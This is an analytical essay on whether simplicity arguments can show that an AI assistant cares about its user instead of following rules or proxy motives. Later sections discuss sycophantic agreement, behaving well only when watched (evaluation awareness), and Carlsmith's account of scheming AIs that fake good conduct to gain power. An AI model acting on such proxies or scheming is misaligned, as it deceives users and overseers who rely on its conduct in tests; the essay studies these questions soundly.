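Defenders of care can answer the demand for a justification without assuming that short hypotheses are more probable. They can point out that "the assistant follows some rule set or other" covers an enormous number of possibilities, most of them nothing like kindness. If each broad theory gets the same prior probability, and that probability is divided among the theory's specific versions, then each version of a theory with many versions gets only a little, as with the mixtures of agents and devices. Statisticians call this penalty the Bayesian Occam factor. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* sets out the reasoning and credits it to earlier work in philosophy and machine learning.

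Suppose there are ten kinds of situation, each with four possible actions, exactly one of which is caring. There are 4^10, or 1,048,576, ways to assign one action to each kind. Suppose also that agents make no mistakes, and that care and "some rule set or other" begin with even odds. We then watch the assistant take the caring action in all ten kinds.

- If it has a caring motive, the probability of this record is 1.
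- If it has a rule set, and every rule set is equally likely, the probability is 1/1,048,576.

The odds are now 1,048,576 to 1 in favour of care. One rule set matches care perfectly, so the record is no evidence against it. It is improbable because it began with less than a millionth of the prior probability shared among the rule sets. This penalty is 20 bits, exactly the number needed to record ten choices among four actions. So a prior that isn't based on length can reproduce the penalty for length, provided we have no reason to expect one rule set more than another.

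We have to treat care the same way. If it is one of a thousand equally likely goals, and no other goal recommends the same ten actions, then the record has a probability of 1/1,000 under the hypothesis that the agent has some goal. The odds in favour of a goal drop to about 1,049 to 1.

The result also depends on what counts as one theory. The *Notes* acknowledge this problem, using the example of whether Copernicus's and Ptolemy's astronomy are two theories or two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. Someone could likewise treat "it always does what is best for Ruth" as a single theory with two versions, one in which the agent cares and one in which it follows rules. Each version would get half of the theory's probability, and the advantage of a million to one would vanish. The grouping used in the calculation seems more natural if the rules could have been anything.

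### Where the rules came from

People often choose rules for their effects, so the rules could not have required just any action. Suppose that Ruth's assistant came from an agency whose staff wrote its instructions, tried them out on clients and replaced any that seemed to leave a client worse off. These rules would match care because the staff made them match. If the staff checked all ten kinds of situation and always found the caring action, the record has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, and the odds return to 1 to 1.

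| How the rule set arose | Probability of the record | Odds in favour of care |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule set was equally likely | 1/1,048,576 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| Staff chose the rules for six kinds of situation and left four to chance | 1/256 | 256 to 1 |
| Staff chose the rules for all ten kinds | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Even a small chance that somebody chose all ten rules for their helpfulness limits the odds in favour of care. If that chance is 1 in 100, the probability of the record under the rule hypothesis is slightly more than 1/100, so the odds cannot exceed 100 to 1. Adding more kinds of situation doesn't raise this limit, as long as the staff would have covered those too. If the chance is 1 in 10, the limit is 10 to 1.

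An observer who already knows that the staff wanted clients to do well can largely work out which rules they would write. The description length of the rules given that knowledge may therefore be small, even though somebody had to put the right answers into the rulebook.

Selection can also produce regularities without anybody writing a rule. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) describes regularities that persist because they are good design, and compares them to the principles of aerodynamics in the shape of a bird's wing. The bird doesn't need to contain a statement of those principles. An assistant's helpful habits could have survived a similar selection process.

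The dispute therefore depends on whether the process that produced the rules already favoured helpful actions in the kinds of situation where the rules now match care. If it didn't, a rule set that keeps matching care is a very unlikely coincidence, and the Occam factor counts heavily against it. That penalty largely disappears if the process did favour helpful actions. Developers of AI assistants select for conduct that looks helpful, so the condition is met at least in the situations they trained and tested on. It is less certain elsewhere, but a match there shouldn't be put down to pure chance, because a sensible general rule often gives the right answer in cases its author never considered.

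Selection makes helpful conduct probable from a caring assistant too, so it doesn't favour rules over care. The coincidence argument does establish that helpfulness mattered somewhere in the history of the conduct, perhaps only to the people who chose the rules. The philosopher Ned Block describes a man, Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the skill in his play is theirs.

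### A table too large for the universe

The story comes from Block's 1981 article *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which tries to show that perfect conduct does not guarantee the right inner process. Block was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. He noted that only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. In principle, a large team could write out all those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his imaginary Aunt Bertha. The machine stores these conversations. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

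Such a machine would have a sensible answer to anything the judge could type, yet Block judged it to have "the intelligence of a toaster". He extended the argument to action by treating sensory input as a finite series of finely graded signals, so that a table could also control a robot. For Ruth's assistant, people who were fond of her would fill in a table beforehand with every course that two years could take and the caring action at each point. If Block is right, the assistant would treat her perfectly without caring about her at all. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

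Block knew that the table would be enormous. He arbitrarily put the number of sensible twenty-word sentences at 10^15, which gives 10^1500 strings of a hundred sentences, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, even if no one could build it. Logical possibility is enough for an argument against defining intelligence as a capacity for certain behaviour, but someone who wants to know what is probably inside an actual assistant can ask for more than logical possibility.

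*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) gives a two-step argument that draws on physics. The first step is to infer a general capacity from a sample of conversations. Suppose a judge draws conversational openings at random from all possible ones, and the machine responds sensibly to at least three quarters of them. If the machine could handle no more than half of all possible openings, the chance of such a good result would be about 1 in 500 after 100 trials and about 1 in 10^27 after 1,000. But a table that covers half of all possible conversations must grow exponentially with their length.

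The second step limits the storage. Shieber supposed that a bit could fit into the smallest volume that physics allows, about 10^−35 metres across, which gives 10^105 bits per cubic metre. He took the volume of the universe to be at most 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are more possible texts of about 670 characters than such a store could hold. A text of that length has about 140 words and takes less than a minute to say. Even if the universe held 10^1200 bits, the limit would be about 800 words.

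This makes a literal table an unreasonable explanation of any assistant that handles a wide range of situations, though Ruth's two years are not a random sample of what could happen to her. It does not exclude general rules. If 670 yes-or-no facts could affect what would help her, a table with a line for every combination would need more than 10^201 lines. The rule "if her speech slurs, call an ambulance" depends on one fact and covers half of the combinations.

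A set of 1,000 rules, each mentioning ten facts and ending in one of four actions, takes about 106,000 bits, or 13 kilobytes. Picking one fact out of 670 takes about 9.4 bits and stating whether it holds takes one more. Choosing the action takes two bits, so each rule takes about 106. A thousand rules might not be enough to match a caring agent's behavior in every situation, but a phone can store millions.

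Block had already suggested that a compact machine with a few stored conversations and "a bag of tricks" might do as well as most people in the test. He took his examples of tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and turning them into questions. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and allows that some other argument might still show that passing the test is not enough.

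### Cause, summary or the whole of the motive

Even if care gives the shorter description of the assistant's conduct, people who accept this can still disagree about what it shows.

One view is that a pattern in behaviour is evidence of an inner cause. Dennett illustrates this with six frames of 900 dots that show five black bars under varying amounts of random speckle. He made them with a program that printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, and then added noise. Anyone who guessed that a regular process had produced the frames would have been right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor takes this view of beliefs. He holds that the pattern we notice in people's behaviour reflects structures in the brain that have the same pattern with less noise. If nobody selected the assistant's conduct, the coincidence argument strongly supports this view.

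Its main difficulty is that quite different processes can leave the same pattern. Dennett made another set of frames by scattering dots more thickly around five positions, then repeatedly recolouring the dots in a small window to match the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although no step of the process printed a bar. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test: a physical system has a pattern only if a short program can interpret the system as having it. Applying this test to the assistant would mean examining its states as well as its actions, so its conduct would no longer be the only evidence.

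Others regard the caring description as a convenient summary. The best argument for this is that the model with the best score can change while the agent stays the same. Sober imagines a chimpanzee that can deliver food to itself, to a neighbour, to both or to neither. It feeds both 49% of the time, only itself 46%, only the neighbour 3% and neither 2%. A pluralist model fits these choices slightly better than a purely selfish one because it has an extra parameter for concern about the neighbour. That parameter raises the model's Akaike score by about 0.00128 per trial but carries a fixed penalty of 1 point. The selfish model therefore scores higher up to about 780 trials and the pluralist one after that, even though the chimpanzee hasn't changed. The score estimates only which model will predict better when fitted to that much data.

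Stopping there leaves the summary's success unexplained. Dennett points out that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart represents the coast accurately. If "she matters to it" keeps predicting what the assistant does in new kinds of situation, it is natural to ask what about the assistant makes those predictions succeed. Someone who doesn't ask may predict just as well, but has given up on the original question.

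Dennett himself thinks the pattern may be all there is to having the motive. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot listing, whether or not anyone has found it. His best case is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer from about 10^13 of these cells. The rule would predict every cell perfectly, but anyone who saw that the grid was playing chess could usually predict what came next by looking for a good move, without tracking trillions of cells. Both the chess player and the cells are real. In the same way, rules could produce the assistant's behaviour and care could be the pattern in that behaviour, so C and R would not be rivals.

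The main objection is that this view makes care too easy to have. The conduct of Block's table would compress just as well as the conduct of a devoted friend, so on this view the table would care about Ruth. Dennett could reply that no such table will ever exist, but that reply doesn't cover a 13-kilobyte rulebook that somebody wrote to look kind. Dennett also describes two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but interpret it as running different programs, so one sees an error where the other sees correct operation. He holds that there is no fact about which program it really is. If so, there may be no fact about whether Ruth's assistant forgot the tablets that morning or followed a strange rule perfectly.

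## The case that simplicity favours other motives as much

Even if no rule set of reasonable length explains what Ruth's assistant does, and a short motive explains it well, that motive need not be care. A wish for her approval is also short to state. So is a wish to harm her, and it is hard to say what rules that motive out, even though it sounds absurd as an explanation of kindness.

### Splitting conduct into wants and planning

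In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. People forget things, misjudge odds and give up too early, so their conduct reflects both what they want and how well they pursue it. The conduct of an assistant that forgets the tablets one morning also reflects both.

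Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe an agent in two parts. Its reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. Its planner p is whatever turns a reward function into conduct, with all its skill, biases and lapses. The outcome is a policy π, which specifies the action that the agent takes in each situation:

p(R) = π.

Their observer already knows the whole policy and wants to recover p and R, so more observation can't help. Real observers know much less, so this assumption is generous.

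Their first theorem is that any reward function R fits any policy π, because there is always a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p ignore the reward and always produce π. Other ambiguities about rewards are less serious. Doubling all of an agent's rewards, for example, changes neither its conduct nor its preferences. If we know that an agent always acts optimally, we can narrow down its reward by watching it in many environments. When we don't know how it plans, that may not help at all, and a wrong guess can lead to a large loss. As long as every reward function remains possible, anything an observer does on the agent's behalf will, under some reward function, cause at least half the worst possible loss.

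A planner that ignores its reward looks contrived, and one would expect a preference for simple hypotheses to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the length of a pair (p, R) by its Kolmogorov complexity, and they build three "degenerate" pairs out of the policy alone:

- The indifferent planner follows the policy whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere.
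- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.

Suppose that on the morning Ruth's speech became slurred, the assistant could call an ambulance, ring her nephew or wait. The table gives invented rewards for five assistants, all of which call the ambulance.

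| Assistant | Ambulance | Nephew | Wait | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about Ruth | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.8 | Highest reward |
| Runs on habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the reward |
| Wants to do the prescribed thing | 1 | 0 | 0 | Highest reward |
| Hates doing the prescribed thing | −1 | 0 | 0 | Lowest reward |
| Wishes Ruth harm, plans backwards | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | Lowest reward |

The ill-wisher in the last row comes from reversing both parts of the caring assistant. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. This assistant wants Ruth to suffer but always picks the action that least serves that wish.

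All four rivals take few extra symbols to specify. In the shortest pair that produces the conduct, whatever it is, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. A few more symbols express that policy as a habit, or as a reward for conforming. If this step takes at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. Negating both the planner and the reward turns the caring assistant into the ill-wisher, and adds little more than two minus signs.

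### How serious these rivals are

A few extra bits can matter. If the two minus signs take two characters, or 16 bits, a simplicity prior favours care over the backward ill-wisher by 65,536 to 1. But in a language built around minimising instead of maximising, the ill-wisher might have the shorter description.

A better reply is to ask what would make it true that the assistant wishes Ruth harm if it always does what it expects to harm her least. Engineers often write programs that minimise an error, and nobody concludes that such a program wants the error to be high and keeps failing. If a program uses a number only to make its choices, then (p, R) and (−p, −R) look like two notations for the same agent. We have more evidence about people's wishes, because a wish also affects what they hope for, regret and admit to. Someone could conceivably wish others harm and help them by mistake every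 time, but we would need that further evidence to believe it.

The assistant that runs on habit is a more serious rival, since many things act without wanting anything. It matters whether the habit pair is shorter than care or only nearly as short as the shortest pair. If the shortest way to generate the conduct is a caring objective and a planner, then the habit pair has to contain both, plus the wrapping, so care is slightly shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann also need to claim that the pair we would find reasonable is much longer than the shortest one. They offer this as a conjecture, supported mostly by qualitative arguments about human beings.

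One argument is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of what those people wanted has to specify the size of every such bias. A second is that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions, so any account includes choices that people's conduct doesn't determine. A third is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from what they do, without success.

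These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complicated, but not that something shorter generates the conduct. The policy already contains the biases, so every pair has to reproduce their effects. A reasonable pair also specifies which of those effects are mistakes, and whether this takes many extra bits is an open question. Similarly, physicists could say that the universe began empty and that its laws are a list of everything that has happened since. This theory would be only slightly longer than the shortest real one, yet physicists still expect simplicity to lead them to the right laws.

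Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result, like any comparison of description lengths, depends on the language. They call a language reasonable if the wrapping operations are short in it, but they leave how short to intuition, so they describe their main propositions as semi-formal. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. If we also count running time, the habit pair still counts as simple, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the length of only the reward or only the planner also fails, because each degenerate pair has either a trivial reward or a trivial planner. Even if we required the two to be of similar length, an agent that acts from habit in some situations and from a wish to conform in others might still qualify.

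### Labels and knowledge of the planner

An observer can narrow down the assistant's motives further by learning which of its actions were mistakes. The assistant never makes a mistake by its own standards under the habit pair or the greedy pair, and everything it does is a mistake under the anti-greedy pair. So if we learn that forgetting the tablets was a mistake and calling the ambulance was not, we can exclude all three. We can also exclude the ill-wisher, for whom calling the ambulance was the mistake. With many examples labelled this way, somebody could form a workable idea of what the assistant wants without a general theory of rationality, much as children learn what "wanting" means.

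But someone has to supply the labels. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and that these judgments often agree. They infer that people share beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these beliefs from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions. A neighbour who labels the ambulance a success for Ruth's assistant has assumed that the assistant wants what a kind person would want, which is the point in dispute.

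Knowledge of how the agent works doesn't beg the question in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging her chances by his confidence. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, but either would lead her to call. If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether it estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called if it was above a half, or estimated it from Bob's manner and called if it was below a half. We could learn her motive this way only if the variables in the code meant what their names suggest.

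If engineers know that the assistant scores its options by their expected results and picks the highest-scoring one, they can rule out that it means harm or acts out of habit. But they still don't know what the score measures. It could measure many things other than Ruth's welfare and still lead the assistant to send the same ambulance.

### Approval, agreement and reward

A proxy motive is an objective other than welfare that leads to nearly the same actions in training. Examples include pleasing the user, telling the user what they already believe, and gaining reward from trainers, none of which requires a strange planner.

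In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, Simon Skade explains how such a motive could arise in a simplified chatbot, in which an actor proposes replies, a model predicts how the user will respond, and a critic scores the proposals. People reward answers that look harmless, helpful and honest, and training adjusts the critic until its scores predict those rewards. The critic can use the model's internal states as well as the text.

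To value honesty, the critic must compare the proposed reply with what the model represents as true. Skade thinks the model would probably make this comparison anyway, because false statements affect how users respond. But the model also represents what the user believes, and probably compares the reply with that too. "Say what is true" and "say what the user believes" therefore take one comparison each, so neither is much simpler than the other. Agreement with the user predicts the ratings better. When the chatbot deceives someone who doesn't notice, an honesty score predicts a low reward, but the reward is high. When it tells a user something true that the user thinks is wrong, the score predicts a high reward, but the reward is low. Each case weakens whatever pattern in the critic favoured honesty.

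Kindness does slightly worse in Skade's comparison. "What the user wants" means roughly what the user would like if they knew all the consequences, which is harder to compute than whether they will like the answer and predicts the ratings less well.

The claim about simplicity rests on guesses about what the model already computes, but we can put numbers on the claim about prediction. The data to encode are now the ratings, not the assistant's conduct. Suppose people mark 1,000 answers as good or bad, and honesty predicts 95% of the marks while agreement predicts 99%. Encoding the marks takes about 286 bits with honesty and 81 with agreement, so honesty's description would have to be about 206 bits shorter than agreement's to make up the difference. If better-informed raters raised honesty's accuracy to 98%, the gap would fall to about 61 bits. If the raters never made a mistake, the two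 would predict equally well, and only their lengths would distinguish them. In this example, the raters' errors count against honesty far more than any extra length does.

Skade warns that a real system would probably learn something messier. The critic in the example also starts from nothing, while current language models start from human writing. Skade thinks this probably helps explain why they are mostly nice.

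Ruth trusted her nephew and hoped to hear that he was right about the investment he recommended. An assistant that aimed to agree with her, or to please her that evening, would have praised it. This one told her plainly that it was bad, which is strong evidence against both motives. It isn't evidence against a wish for her approval over the years, since she would have been much angrier after losing the money. But to keep the approval hypothesis, an observer has to lengthen it from "please her" to "please her in the long run, as she will judge once she knows the outcome". This longer version predicts the same behaviour as care in many of the cases where she will find out.

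A better test is one where the person being helped never finds out what the assistant did. Suppose her electricity company overcharges her by a small amount each month and she doesn't read the bills. An assistant that cares about her would get the error corrected even if nobody ever mentions it. One that wants her approval has no reason to do so unless it also tells her. An assistant that wants reward from its trainers is harder to catch, because it might correct the bill in case they read its records. The tester therefore has to arrange a situation in which the assistant is confident that nobody is checking. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for an earlier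 model. This makes good conduct in tests weaker evidence against the motive "behave well when watched".

Simplicity can even favour a proxy over care. Suppose the nephew says he cares about Ruth, but he visits only when other relatives are there, brings presents she can't use and never rings. Care could still be his motive if he is busy, tactless and dislikes telephones, but that explanation requires a separate excuse for each failure. Hume made a similar complaint about egoists, who have to invent a new story for every kindness. A wish for the family's good opinion would explain all three failures.

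### The dispute over human egoism

Philosophers and psychologists have argued about proxy motives in people for much longer. Psychological egoism is the view that everyone's ultimate desires are for their own benefit, while its opponents hold that people sometimes desire another's good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains that, on the standard account, both are claims about how people's minds work, not about how people should behave. Egoists argue that their view is simpler because it requires fewer kinds of ultimate desire.

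The psychologist C. Daniel Batson looked instead for situations where the motives would lead people to act differently. In his best-known experiments, participants watched a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks, and they could offer to take her place. Some were free to leave early, while others would have to keep watching if they didn't help. Anyone who helps only to relieve their own distress should prefer to leave when leaving is easy. Most participants who felt little empathy left when they could, but most who felt a lot of empathy offered to take the shocks whether or not they could leave.

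Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in their book *Unto Others* (1998) that such results don't settle the matter. External rewards are easy to test, since an experimenter can take them away and see whether people still help. But egoists can also appeal to internal rewards, such as a warm feeling or relief from guilt, which usually accompany helping. Batson replied in *Unto Others: A Service... and a Disservice* (2000) that experiments had already ruled out the explanations they proposed, and that he knew of no plausible egoistic explanation that was left. For example, his team had tested for guilt by giving people a good excuse not to help, and most of those who felt a lot of empathy helped anyway.

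Sober and Wilson nevertheless thought that egoism was probably false, for an evolutionary reason. A parent who directly wants a child to be safe needs only to notice that the child is in danger. An egoistic parent must also feel distress at the danger and expect that helping will relieve it. Each extra step can fail, so natural selection should favour at least some direct concern because it is more reliable. Since this argument relies on natural selection, it doesn't need to assume that shorter explanations are more probable in general. It does assume that the extra steps are prone to failure. If the connection between helping and relief is a fixed part of the mind, rather than a belief that a parent could lose, it may hardly ever fail.

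When people train a chatbot by rating its answers, the same reasoning may favour the proxy, which here is a wish for approval. Raters reward answers they approve of, so a chatbot that wants approval aims directly at the rewarded answer. A chatbot that cares about the raters would choose that answer only if they recognise what is good for them. A process that favours the most direct route to its reward would therefore tend to produce a wish to please in chatbots, although it would tend to produce concern in parents.

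### A wide choice of goals

Approval and agreement have to stay close to what the raters reward. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines an argument without this restriction. An AI system with almost any long-term goal, if it understands that it is in training, might behave well in order to gain the power to pursue that goal later. Carlsmith calls such a system a schemer. On this argument, far more goals could motivate scheming than match what the trainers intended, so the simplest of them is likely to be simpler than any intended goal, and a training process that favours simple goals would favour schemers. In 2022 the researcher Evan Hubinger analysed a version of this argument which assumes that the rival systems share the same world model and way of planning, so that only their goals differ in length.

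Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be very small. Part of the problem is that people confuse a large class with a simple member of it. If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" because it covers more suspects, but that doesn't make any of those suspects a simpler person. Similarly, "the system has some long-term goal" covers many possible goals, but training has to give the system a particular one, and the argument works only if that goal is simple.

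It is also unclear how a simple goal would make an agent simpler overall. A schemer has to understand helpfulness to fake it, so the concept will be in its world model anyway. The only added complexity is in making that concept its goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may well take more to represent, but once a mind has both concepts, it isn't obvious that pursuing one takes more machinery than pursuing the other. Carlsmith sees no particular reason to believe that concepts which are simple to represent are also simple to point at. They would be if a mind kept its concepts in a numbered store, with pleasure at location 15 and *wabi-sabi* at location 125,355, because the larger number takes more bits to write.

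The argument still holds in a weaker form, which Carlsmith thinks is the best one available. Some concepts will be easier to turn into goals than others, whatever the reason, and a schemer could have any of the easiest as its goal. Carlsmith roughly estimates that a simpler goal would save a minute fraction of a large network's capacity. Under a strict simplicity prior, even a small saving would make the simpler goal much more likely, but Carlsmith doesn't assume that training selects systems in proportion to such a prior.

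A schemer also has to work out why good conduct serves its goal and when to stop behaving well, whereas a caring system can go directly from "this would help her" to doing it. If the schemer's extra reasoning takes additional parameters, it could offset the parameters saved by having a simpler goal.

The argument also implies, oddly, that if training selects strongly for simplicity and any long-term goal will do, it should produce systems that pursue the simplest long-term goal, whether or not that goal had anything to do with their training. Carlsmith's example is a system that learns to collect gold coins and ends up wanting to maximise hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and people who worry about schemers usually expect goals closer to the training, such as a lasting desire for gold. They could reply that goals which come up often in training are simpler for the system to adopt.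 But then reward has the same advantage, because it is prominent throughout training, and so does the goal that the trainers specified. If they specified the user's welfare and rated answers accordingly, care has that advantage too.

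## The case that trained networks need not hold the simplest motive

A simplicity prior makes a short motive more probable than a long set of rules. But an AI assistant gets its motives, if it has any, from training, and training may not favor short ones. *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?*, an early forum post, expresses the hope that it does. The author imagines a future voice assistant whose owner says "tell me a story". The assistant could copy a story from the internet or kidnap a great writer and force them to write one. The author predicts that a neural network would copy, because the instructions for copying take far fewer characters. But the author concedes that this claim tends to break down on inspection, since in some languages "tell me a story" could be the whole instruction for either plan.

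The objection to this hope is that training may not be able to reach the short solution, even in an agreed language. A neural network computes with adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them slightly in whatever direction reduces the errors on the training data. It can reach only the solutions that a series of these small improvements leads to, and it doesn't compare complete solutions to pick the shortest.

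### A short solution that training did not find

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, compared the results of training with a known short solution. The task was parity, which means deciding whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. A program can do this by flipping a switch each time it reads a 1. The researchers wrote such a program and translated it into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. They also trained transformers from random weights. Some runs minimised errors alone, while others minimised errors plus the number of bits needed to describe the weights, a version of the two-part code.

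| Starting weights | What training minimised | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Errors | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Errors and description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Errors and description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would score 50% on the longer sequences, so the networks that started from random weights had learned little that carried over to them. The hand-set solution was about 3,000 times shorter than the one that training found, even though training was meant to minimise length. The researchers saw the same failure in a small network that only had to copy its input. One likely reason is that the short solution's weights cluster tightly around several values, whereas training moved the weights towards a single broad cluster.

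Parity is unusually hard to learn because changing any one digit reverses the answer, so a half-right solution does no better than a guess. Care could be learned gradually, since an assistant with a rough idea of what is good for Ruth would already help her more than one with none, and small improvements could refine that idea. The parity result refutes the general claim that training finds the shortest solution that fits, but it leaves open whether training would find care.

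### What "simple" can mean inside a network

Training might still favour solutions that are simple in some other sense. Researchers have proposed several, and they don't all favour care.

Program length favours care if the planner and the world model are not counted. But working out what would help Ruth means repeatedly imagining an action and judging its outcome. A program can state that loop once and run it a thousand times, while an ordinary transformer has separate weights in every layer and must store a step again in each layer that performs it. In Shaw and colleagues' analysis, the description length of such a network can grow with the number of layers, however short the program it carries out.

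Counting the parameters a solution uses comes closer to what training works with. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, point out that a network can memorise its training data, using a relatively large fraction of its weights, or find a general solution that needs only a few. By this measure, care is simpler than a long list of separate rules. The difference is smaller if the rules share weights, for example if the same weights recognise illness for fifty different instructions.

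A third possibility is that training tends to find whatever the largest share of possible weight settings produces. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their study of functions of seven binary digits, explains why the strength of this tendency matters so much. A function's share of the possible settings falls roughly as 2^−K, where K is its complexity, but the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. The two effects cancel, so a network with random weights is about as likely to compute some simple function as some complex one. In the networks with the weakened bias, the simplest functions still had about 10^25 times the average share, but the complex ones were so numerous that they outweighed them, and training couldn't undo this.

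Suppose that caring conduct is a function with a complexity of 30 bits, and that each training example has a yes-or-no answer which an unrelated function gets right half the time. Let the functions at each level of complexity have a combined share of 1, so that care starts with 2^−30. After 30 examples, the functions that still fit have a combined share of about 2^−30 at each level too. If there are a hundred levels, care's share equals that of all of them together after about 37 examples, and each further example doubles its share relative to theirs. With enough examples, care therefore outweighs the rule sets that fit by luck. But a rule set that matches care in every situation computes the same function. Comparing those two would require dividing the function's share between the mechanisms that produce it, and the larger part would go to whichever mechanism leaves the weights more freedom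 to vary.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that applies to neural networks, measures this freedom. Take all the settings of the weights whose error is within ε of the best possible. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

leaving out a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. If cutting ε to a tenth leaves a hundredth of the volume, λ is 2. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters that matter, but in a network it can be much lower, because many weights can change together without affecting the output. Urdshals and colleagues proved that a two-part code exists whose length exceeds the ideal by about λ × log n for n examples. With a million examples, a solution whose λ is lower by 1 is about 20 bits shorter. They also estimated λ in the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models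 with a higher λ tended to be harder to compress without harming their predictions.

Murfet (2024), in *Simple versus Short*, warns against treating λ as a measure of length alone. If a computer occasionally misreads a symbol of its program, a program that still gives the right answer after a misreading has a lower λ than an equally long program that doesn't. Running the program several times and taking a majority vote can give this protection, but it takes longer. It isn't obvious which explanation of Ruth's assistant this supports. A fault in a single motive could spoil the assistant's behavior everywhere, while a fault in one rule spoils it only in the situations that rule covers. But a network could also keep several copies of a motive. Murfet adds that the theory describes Bayesian statistics, and that nobody yet understands how that relates to the training of networks.

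Simplicity can also be measured by how few examples a network needs to learn a solution, as Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) do in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. While the network is learning, each answer takes more bits to encode than it will once learning is complete, and the sum of these extra bits is the solution's description length. If the excess averages 0.4 bits over 500 answers, the description length is 200 bits. A network would quickly learn a rule for something that happens every morning, such as reminding Ruth to take her tablets. A motive that connects her tablets, her investments and her grief would take longer to learn, unless the network already had a concept of her welfare to attach it to.

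The last measure, computation per answer, favours rules. Shaw and colleagues use a version of Kolmogorov complexity that counts only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps. "Do what is best for Ruth" is short, but the assistant has to work out the consequences every time. "If her speech slurs, call an ambulance" gives an answer almost at once, so a network with few layers may be able to apply the rule but not do the reasoning. This advantage shrinks if a language model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, because each step gives it another pass through its layers.

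### How the amount of data changes the solution

Marty and colleagues tested whether description length predicts what trained networks do. On their theory, a network trained on N examples settles on the solution p that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example because p predicts less well than the true pattern. The model cost L(p) has to be paid only once, but the excess data cost D(p) recurs with every example. A cheap, inaccurate solution should therefore win when data are scarce, and an expensive, accurate one when data are plentiful.

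The networks classified images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was 5 or more. The shape of the digit was one clue. The researchers also coloured the digits red or green and divided the images into two groups, in which the colours had opposite meanings. In some versions, a strip of pixels at the edge, which they call a watermark, showed which group the image was in.

In one experiment, three quarters of the images came from one group and there was no useful watermark. Colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while shape always gave it but was harder to learn. The theory predicts a switch from colour to shape as the training set grows. In another experiment, the groups were equal in size, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time. Colour and watermark together always gave the label, but a network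 had to memorise 100 different watermarks to use them. Here the theory predicts a switch from shape to watermarks.

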